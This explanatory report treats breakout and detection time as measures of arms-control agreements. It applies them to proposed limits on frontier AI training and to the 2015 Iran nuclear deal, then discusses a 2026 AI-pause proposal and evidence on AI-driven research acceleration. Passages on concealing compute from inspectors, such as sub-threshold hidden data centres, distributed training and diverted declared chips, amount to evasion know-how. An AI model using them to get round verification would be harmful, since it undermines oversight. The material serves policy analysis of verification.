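# Breakout Time and Detection Time as Measures of an AI Agreement's Value

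## What breakout time and detection time measure

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the day it decides to break an agreement, to reach a capability the agreement forbids. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, above all from the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed at a breakout time of a year. Researchers have since applied it to proposals for limiting the most powerful AI systems. Such an agreement might forbid training AI models above a certain size, or building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A government that gives something up by signing will want to know what happens if another signatory cheats.

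The answer also depends on detection time and response time. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other parties have evidence they accept as sufficient to act on. Response time runs from then until a countermeasure stops or offsets the violation. For example, the other parties could stop a violation by cutting the power to a data centre, or offset it by restarting their own AI programmes so that the cheater gains no lead.

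Detection time continues after the first suspicion. If a satellite photographs odd cooling equipment behind a warehouse, somebody still has to rule out innocent explanations and then persuade one or more governments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two rival powers, cites as a precedent a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms. That assessment separated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Detection time as defined here includes both collecting and judging, which is one reason it can be much longer than the time to a first tip-off.

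### The basic condition

An agreement protects its parties only while

$$\text{breakout time} > \text{detection time} + \text{response time}$$

The left side minus the right side is the warning margin. If it is positive, the others can act before the cheater has what it wanted, but if it is negative, they may be too late even if they learn everything about the violation. In Gan's version of the condition, a leading country has paused and a follower secretly carries on. The delay in detection plus the delay in carrying out a response must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. Gan adds that a pause with a fixed end date limits the exposure, since the leader will restart on that date whether or not it has detected the cheating.

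An agreement's terms come in units that nobody can compare directly, such as numbers of chips, sizes of training runs, inspectors, cameras and sanctions. The condition converts all of them into time. A cap on chips that lengthens breakout by 60 days adds as much to the margin as inspections that bring detection forward by 60 days, so negotiators can ask which is cheaper or easier to accept. The condition also sets a minimum for an agreement to meet. A treaty that lengthens a cheater's path from 30 days to 100 still falls short if the other parties need 180 days to find and stop the project, because the cheater finishes first.

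A positive margin can also deter cheating, because a government that expects others to stop it before it gains anything useful has little reason to begin. A government that cannot tell whether others comply may never sign an agreement. Harack and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. The margin does not measure how much any government wants to cheat or how bad the result would be.

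Breakout time is measured from the decision to break out, and detection time from the first violation, which may come later. A state might first spend six months lawfully hiring researchers and putting up buildings. Those months lengthen its breakout time but give the others no violation to detect. Subtracting detection time from breakout time then overstates the margin, so a careful estimate would count only the part of the breakout that comes after the first violation.

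### The chance of detection by a given date

Detection time also varies between projects. The same inspection system might detect one secret project in two weeks and miss another for years, so an average can overstate the delay for some projects and understate it for others.

Gan's model assumes the same small chance of a conclusive finding in every month, at a rate of *m* findings per month. The average wait is then 1/*m* months, and the chance of a finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With Gan's window of 12 months and rate of about 0.032, the chance of catching the violation in time is about 32%. Given the payoffs that Gan assumes, this is just enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The average wait, however, is about 31 months, far longer than the window, so anyone who put that average into the basic condition would wrongly conclude that the monitoring was worthless.

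Deterring a rational government takes a lower chance of detection than protecting against one that cheats anyway. At that same rate, a secret advance succeeds 68% of the time. A party would want a much higher chance of detection if it worries about a reckless or badly informed rival, or if it thinks one success would be catastrophic.

The average wait can also make a monitoring system look better than it is. If the average wait equals the window, the constant-rate formula gives a 63% chance of detection in time, so more than a third of violations are not found in time. The useful measure of any monitoring scheme is therefore its chance of finding a violation by the last day on which a response would still work, which is breakout time minus response time.

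### From chips to days

Most estimates of breakout time for AI start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To train a large model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it and gradually adjusts its internal numbers, using thousands of specialised chips at once. Each operation is one FLOP. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power from any type of chip.

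No training run reaches the peak speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, and some break down. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. The last quantity is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as researchers find better methods, so a model that once needed 10^27 FLOP may later need a third of that. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year, and it can be used to compare runs from different years.

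The simplest formula for breakout time puts these together:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u \times e}$$

Here *C* is the compute the forbidden capability would require with base-year methods, *N* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each chip, *u* is the utilisation, and *e* is the efficiency gain since the base year.

Suppose a capability needs 10^27 FLOP, and a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents that it can run at 40% utilisation. The chips do 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so the run takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. If the other parties need 120 days to detect the run and 60 to respond, the agreement passes, because they can finish responding about 109 days before the run ends.

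Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the state's stock of chips doubles, because the agreement restricts training runs but not chip purchases. The denominator then grows sixfold each year.

| | Efficiency gain | H100-equivalents | Breakout time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 1 | 100,000 | 289 days | +109 days |
| One year later | 3 | 200,000 | 48 days | −132 days |
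| Two years later | 9 | 400,000 | 8 days | −172 days |

If the growth is smooth, the margin reaches zero a little over three months after signing. By the end of the first year, the response alone takes longer than the breakout, so even instant detection would not help. The margin disappears even though nobody has cheated and the inspectors are as good as they were on the first day. Freezing the chip stock at 100,000 would only slow the decline, because efficiency gains alone would reduce breakout time to about 96 days after one year and 32 after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accordingly lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking any such agreement.

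If 120 days is the average detection time and the chance of detection is the same every month, the others have about an 85% chance of finding the state's project within the 229 days available at signing. Even with a margin of 109 days, then, there is about a 15% chance that they won't find it in time. To cut that to 10%, the average detection time would have to fall to about 100 days.

### What the formula leaves out

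The formula covers one training run on chips already installed in a working data centre, with everything else ready. In a real project, developers make many smaller runs to choose a design before they commit months of chip time to a large run, and large runs sometimes fail. The project also has to collect and clean the data and find people who know how to do this work, and a secret project has to recruit them quietly.

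Construction can take up most of the breakout time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest frontier data centre build so far at around four months and the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months. For a state that has to build first, even four months would be far longer than the eight days in the last row of the table. A state that already has the buildings avoids this delay, so a breakout estimate has to specify whose breakout it is.

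All of these omissions make the true breakout time longer than the formula's, but others make it shorter. The formula holds the number of chips fixed during the run, even though the stock in the example doubles every year. If the state could add new chips to the run as they arrived, it would finish in about 231 days instead of 289. If it could also adopt better methods, which is harder to do in the middle of a run, it would finish in about 180 days, leaving no margin at signing.

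A more basic worry is that any figure for the compute a capability requires is a guess, since nobody has built the capability yet. Finke also notes that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that stay under the limit. A state might then reach the forbidden capability, or come close to it, without a training run large enough to violate the limit, which would leave a compute inspector with nothing to detect.

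### Covert and overt breakout

The formula gives very different answers depending on which chips the state uses, and whether it hides them.

In a covert breakout the state uses chips that the others do not know about, or makes hidden use of chips that they do. Secrecy reduces the computing power it can use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size the cooling equipment starts to look like a hotel's or a supermarket's. Their threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But they also conclude that if a state works at concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Using the numbers from the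 worked example, breakout would take almost eight years with 10,000 H100-equivalents and 289 days with 100,000. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, the smaller site would need only about 107 days, with no new chips.

The hidden chips also don't have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, which is known as distributed training. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres.

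Inspectors face a different problem when a state hides forbidden work on chips they know about. The state runs this work alongside permitted work in a declared data centre, one that it has reported to the other parties and opened to monitoring. Scher and Thiergart describe a defence they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, others verify it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. In the example, the forbidden run takes about 690 million H100-hours. A state that could divert only 5% of its 100,000 chips undetected would need nearly 16 years at the starting level of efficiency, so even rough accounting would delay a violation considerably early on.

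*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the search to AI research. It lists 28 candidate mechanisms and separates those that would find covert projects from those that would monitor declared organisations and chips.

In an overt breakout, a state expels the inspectors or announces that it is leaving the agreement, then uses all its chips. Detection time falls to almost nothing, so the condition reduces to whether breakout time is longer than response time. But breakout is also faster, because the state can use its whole stock of chips rather than a hidden fraction. A state with two million H100-equivalents would finish the 10^27 FLOP run in about two weeks, at the efficiency of the first day. A smaller stock of chips, a lower permitted starting point or a faster response would help, but better surveillance would not. A rule on leaving might also help, if states respect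 it. Finke recommends that a party withdrawing from an agreement give four months' notice, a figure taken from the fastest data-centre build.

An agreement can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a single breakout time means little unless the kind of breakout is stated.

### Proposals, and what is in force

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals from 2024 and 2025. Four set an absolute limit on training compute: 10^24 FLOP in a draft by Scher and colleagues, 10^25 in one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in one by Miotti and colleagues and another by Aguirre. The other four cover verification methods and don't specify a limit. Gan tests a later scenario, Plan A of the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

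The margin depends on how far the forbidden capability lies beyond these limits, and a low limit increases that distance. The limits are not breakout points in themselves. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

No agreement that limits the training of frontier AI is in force in early December 2026. The nearest thing is a set of understandings between Washington and Beijing. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). (The White House text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The dialogue is also meant to share testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation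 and competition* (2026) reported before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel might one day shorten a response. But the two countries have announced no cap on chips, training or capability, and without one there is no forbidden point from which to calculate a breakout time.

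## The Iran nuclear deal and its one-year target

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. When the talks began, Iran could have made enough uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The US negotiators had instructions to lengthen this time to a year and keep it there for a decade or more. In this debate "breakout time" usually means the time needed to make the material for one bomb, excluding the time needed to build the bomb afterwards.

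### One bomb's worth of uranium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the kind of atom that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, and weapons designers want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the UN system, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20% or more U-235, a significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

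A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in series. They measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU, which depend on how much material goes through and how far its enrichment changes:

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and each *x* is the share of U-235 in that material. Suppose a plant makes 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% U-235 and leaves 0.35% U-235 in its waste. It needs about 6,900 kg of natural uranium, and the formula gives about 5,000 SWU. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, also uses the round figure of 5,000 SWU.

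Most of this work comes early. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are U-235, and ignore any losses. To reach 3.5%, the plant has to remove 800 of the other atoms. Going on to 20% means removing another 165, and the last step to 90% only about 27. A stock of partly enriched uranium is therefore a large head start. The breakout formula subtracts it:

$$T = \frac{S - S_0}{n \times c}$$

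*S*₀ is the work already done on the stock, *n* is the number of centrifuges and *c* is the yearly output of each. The formula has much the same structure as the one for AI training, with centrifuges in place of chips.

### Why the 2015 limits came to about a year

The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years it also capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, weighed as gas. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium and, by the formula above, represents at most about 860 SWU of enrichment work already done. Breakout time also depends on how well an IR-1 performs, which was disputed. The US government assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year per centrifuge and Iran 0.66, according to another Washington Institute analysis. Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of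 the Nuclear Agreement*, derived 0.79 from the plant's production data.

| Output per IR-1 (SWU a year) | Whose figure | From natural uranium only | Starting with the 300 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | US, upper | 12 months | 10 months |
| 0.9 | US, lower | 13 months | 11 months |
| 0.79 | Lincy and Milhollin | 15 months | 12 months |
| 0.66 | Iran | 18 months | 15 months |

These times assume that the centrifuges start at once and waste nothing. In practice, engineers would need time to reconnect them for higher enrichment, and some would break, so the official estimate of about 12 months is reasonable. Lincy and Milhollin also get 12 months, but they assume a smaller bomb and don't count the 300 kg. Their bomb has 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium in its core, which takes about 4,000 SWU to produce.

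Before the 2013 interim agreement, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. Reaching that level takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

The cap on Iran's uranium stock lengthened breakout more than the cut in centrifuges did. In late 2015 Iran had about 8,300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, and Lincy and Milhollin estimated that one bomb required 1,053 kg. With that much to spare, an operator can take the easily separated U-235 and discard waste that is still richer than natural uranium, which reduces the work to 955 SWU. On their figures, 9,000 centrifuges would have finished this work in 1.6 months. Cutting the number to 5,060 without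 reducing the stock would have lengthened this to only 2.9 months. The 300 kg allowed under the cap is too little to make a bomb this way.

Negotiators could trade these limits against each other. Defense One notes that a larger stock with fewer centrifuges could give the same breakout time.

### Inspections and sanctions

The IAEA also uses the term "detection time", but for a planning target, which its 2001 glossary defines as the longest time that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its discovery. The targets were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. They roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, which the agency put at one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to twelve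 months for low-enriched uranium. When inspectors compare accounting records with measured quantities, the agency plans for either a 90% or a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the case.

A one-year detection target would be far too slow for a state with enough low-enriched uranium to break out in two months. The 2015 deal therefore gave inspectors daily access, on request, to Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant.

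Sites that Iran had not declared were harder to inspect. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and hear Iran's answer. If it was still not satisfied and requested access, the two sides had 14 days to agree on a visit or an alternative. After that, the deal's Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. The process could therefore take up to 24 days from the request. Each of the eight parties had one vote on the commission, and five votes were enough for a decision, so the Americans and Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

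Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, but how much a state can remove depends on what it is hiding. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, for months while it refurbished the building. The samples they later took still contained particles of enriched uranium. Computer simulations, or tests with ordinary explosives, would leave much less behind.

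If Iran refused access, a party could start the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle the complaint. If that failed, foreign ministers, an advisory board or both at once had another 15 days, and the Commission then had five days to consider the board's opinion. After those 35 days, the complaining party could notify the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the United States, Britain or France could each bring the sanctions back alone.

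The sequence, from a request for access to restored sanctions, comes to 89 days if nobody agrees to an extension. That leaves about 276 days of a one-year breakout for somebody to become suspicious before the request and for the sanctions to work afterward. Sanctions do not physically stop enrichment, so response time continues until Iran gives in or another countermeasure, such as an air strike, ends the work.

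### The argument over the measure

Supporters of the deal presented the 12 months as proof of success, while opponents complained that it was too short. Other critics thought the figure was nearly meaningless. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published by the US think tank FPRI while Kerry was secretary of state, argues that one bomb's worth of uranium is not much of an achievement, because a government that ran the risk of breaking out would want several bombs. The figure also leaves out the time needed to design a weapon, shape its metal core and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have said that this work could take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

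I think the better reply concerns visibility, though one could also reply that these omissions make the estimate cautious, since the real path to a weapon is longer.

Enrichment is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, and it needs a large plant. The Arms Control Association concedes that the later steps would be easier to hide, so enrichment is the last step the other parties can expect to observe.

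Critics also disputed the estimate's inputs. Iran kept thousands of disconnected centrifuges in storage, and the political scientist Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to think it would leave them there during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* agrees that Iran would use them, but argues that installing and balancing thousands of machines takes considerable time and that the US estimate accounted for this. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, estimated in The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months* that adding 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of a better model would reduce breakout time to seven or eight months, including installation.

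The size of the bomb matters even more. Lincy and Milhollin cite experts who think that a moderately skilled team could build a bomb with 7 kg of weapon-grade uranium if it accepted a smaller explosion. With their other assumptions unchanged, that would cut the breakout time from 12 months to a little over five. So the one-year figure was a good summary of one set of assumptions, and it was much more useful for comparing two sets of limits than for predicting a date.

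The one-year breakout time was also temporary, because the centrifuge limits were due to loosen after a decade. President Obama told the US broadcaster NPR in April 2015 that breakout time might fall almost to zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* examines when Iran could cut its breakout time to less than four weeks without breaking the rules. The deal's defenders could only answer that a decade of limits was worth having and that some of the inspections would continue after that.

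### How long Natanz and Fordow stayed hidden

The 12-month target applied to declared plants. NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal* reports that many experts considered breakout at a declared plant an artificial scenario, and that some worried more about secret plants. Defense One argues that Iran would need much longer to break out using only secret sites. But the other parties would probably also need much longer to notice.

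Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000. An Iranian exile group revealed the plant publicly in Washington in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003. They found about 160 assembled centrifuges and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Iran argued that it did not yet have to report the plant, because its inspection agreement required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Later that year it admitted to a centrifuge programme going back 18 years, including tests with uranium that it should have reported.

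Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, followed a similar course. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Iran said it had decided to build there in 2007, but satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. US officials said they had watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. Those years count as detection time, because other governments need more than a suspicion about a tunnel before they will act.

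Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges for Fordow. By Lincy and Milhollin's figures, they would have needed about 20 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, or about five months from low-enriched uranium taken from Natanz, a diversion inspectors might have missed. Both plants became known before they had enriched any uranium. Detection took years, but so did construction, and the warning margin stayed positive. This is only partly encouraging, because the record includes only the sites that were found.

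### After the United States left

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, and in January 2019 US intelligence still estimated breakout time at about 12 months. Iran then began to exceed the limits one at a time, usually telling the IAEA beforehand. It passed the 300 kg cap on 1 July 2019, and inspectors confirmed this the same day.

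By late February 2020 breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6), according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*. The Arms Control Association put it at three to six months that June. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, which by the formula above is about 97% of the work needed to produce weapon-grade uranium. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that breakout would take about 12 days.

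Inspectors came to see much less of the programme over the same period. Iran ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021 and removed cameras in 2022. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) described Iranian experiments with shortcuts between enrichment levels.

The other parties knew about the main breaches almost at once, yet UN sanctions did not return for more than six years. The United States tried to restore them in August 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had given up the right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, but did not pursue it because they hoped to revive the deal. They did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The 65 days in the deal's text were the minimum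 time for a government that had already decided to restore sanctions.

Iran spent years within weeks of having enough material for a bomb without building one. This supports the Arms Control Association's argument, made as early as 2020, that breakout time measures what a state can do, not what it intends. Iran's record does not show that the short margin was safe, because other countries would have had only days to respond if Iran had decided to build a bomb.

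### The strikes and the events of 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants and ended the inspections that made a breakout estimate possible. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the attack began, and it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

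Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on a memorandum that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran still refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the arrangement soon collapsed. Iran's remaining stock would be enough for as many as 11 weapons if enriched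 further, and most of it is probably underground at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). In early November, Iran was reviewing new proposals from mediators. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

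Nobody outside Iran can now estimate its breakout time with confidence, because the size of its enriched uranium stock and the number of surviving centrifuges are unknown. Limits like those of 2015 would also give a shorter breakout time than they did then, because Iran's newer centrifuges enrich much faster than the IR-1 and a treaty cannot remove the knowledge of how to build them. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity calculates that even a deal removing every centrifuge and all enriched uranium would give a breakout time of only six or seven months, assuming Iran had replacement centrifuges on hand.

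## A 2026 proposal to keep every party two to three years from dangerous AI

In September 2026 an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, proposed designing an AI pause around a minimum breakout time, as the Iran negotiators had done with their one-year target. Its author rushed to publish it before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and conceded parts of it were probably underspecified.

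The proposal sets the limits of a pause by working backwards from the danger, which its author considers better than simply capping chips or training compute. It counts AI as dangerous once it can carry out AI research and improve itself with no human help (full recursive self-improvement), or once it can help people carry out mass-casualty biological attacks. The strongest permitted model must be weak enough that a skilled, well-resourced team would still need at least two to three years to get from it to dangerous AI. A model that is harmless in itself could therefore be over the limit, because a cheater could use it to build a dangerous one sooner than that.

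### Setting the limit

The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react, but admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years because any estimate for AI could be badly wrong. If the true time is a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years still leaves one year, while an estimate of one year leaves only four months.

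The difference greatly affects the chance of detecting a project in time. In the earlier example, detection takes 120 days on average, with the same chance of detection every day, and the response takes 60 days. With those numbers, the other parties have about a 92% chance of finding the project in time if breakout takes a year, but only about 40% if it takes four months.

The author thought that developers were only one to two years from full recursive self-improvement, so freezing AI at the September frontier would not meet the two-to-three-year target. The essay therefore suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, the billions of numbers that training produces and that a model cannot run without. The author's instinct was to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

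That only works down to the level of the best open-weight models, which are publicly available and can't be recalled. The author estimated that these were six to eight months behind the frontier. Adding the two estimates gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which might meet the two-year minimum but falls short of three years. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the researchers who built the destroyed models would remember how they did it and would rebuild them faster.

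The rest of the breakout time has to come from limiting chips. According to the proposal, a pause that permits GPT-6 and some number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits an older model, Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. Negotiators could then choose between keeping better models and keeping more chips.

The limit would also move. A pause would ban research on algorithmic efficiency, but the author expects some of it to continue illegally and leak. Suppose the strongest permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and somebody publishes a method that raises efficiency by 20%. The authority running the pause should then consider ordering Model 8 destroyed and making Model 7 the new limit. If somebody releases an open-weight model above the limit, the authority can't take the model back, so it would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

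### Why the last fifth goes fastest

The case for such a low limit rests on AI's help with AI research. Each new model makes researchers faster at building the next one, so the author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to danger to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%. (Uranium enrichment also gets easier towards the end, but there the arithmetic is exact.)

A small model shows how much time this could cost. Let *x* be the percentage of the way to the dangerous level, measured by the amount of research that people would have to do without AI. Suppose that a project has a fixed number of chips and that, from 60% onwards, its research speed doubles with every 20 points:

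$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v \times 2^{(x-60)/20}$$

Here *v* is the speed at 60%. If *L* is the time the last 20 points take, the breakout time from a limit at *x* is

$$T(x) = L\left(2^{(100-x)/20} - 1\right)$$

With *L* set at 12 months, purely for illustration, the formula gives these times:

| Strongest permitted model | Breakout time | If time simply followed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the way | 36 months | 36 months |
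| 68% | 24 months | 29 months |
| 80% | 12 months | 18 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 9 months |

Raising the limit from 60% to 80% halves the remaining distance but cuts the breakout time by two thirds, to 12 months rather than the 18 one would expect from distance alone.

How long the project would take depends heavily on how strong the feedback is. In this example, the project starts at 60% and moves at about 0.6 points a month. If AI gave no further speed-up, the project would need about 67 months to cover the other 40 points. If its speed doubled every 20 points, it would need 36 months, and if it doubled every 10 points, about 22. The starting pace is the same in each case, so measuring the present pace cannot show which is right. The parties would also get little new evidence about the feedback during a pause, because nobody could lawfully move forward.

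A mistake about the starting point does as much damage. If the parties permit a model that they estimate to be at 60% and it is actually at 80%, the breakout time is 12 months instead of 36, which uses up the proposal's entire allowance for error.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent about three months studying Anthropic's research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and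 colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the study. If training compute and better methods had each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

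Better methods need both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and the labour speed-up must be four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

The same assumption allows a rough comparison between limits on chips and limits on models. A project that starts at 80% in the table needs 12 months to break out. If it lost half its chips while people still did most of the research, its speed would fall by about 30%, and it would need 17 months. But if AI did nearly all the research, losing half the chips would halve the labour as well as the experiments, because the AI also runs on chips. Breakout would then take 24 months, the same delay as lowering the limit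 on models from 80% to 68%. So as AI takes over the research, a chip limit becomes more effective and a growing stock of chips becomes more dangerous.

Models are also improving quickly at individual tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set. Two more years at that rate would multiply the figure by about 100, to well over a year of full-time human work.

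These measurements don't capture judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models on such tasks.

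OpenAI's results are just as uneven. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents finished 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, measured by how long a person would take, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI's September post with the same main title (2026) warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress slower than such figures suggest. People at the company still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

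This evidence supports the proposal's basic premise, since a team that breaks out today would work faster than one using 2024 models. It is weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing until AI reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's researchers also have unreleased models and very large amounts of compute, so a hidden project limited to older models and a few thousand chips would get less help from AI.

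### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Whether the speed-up keeps growing is part of a wider argument over an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In the autumn of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came round to expecting one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

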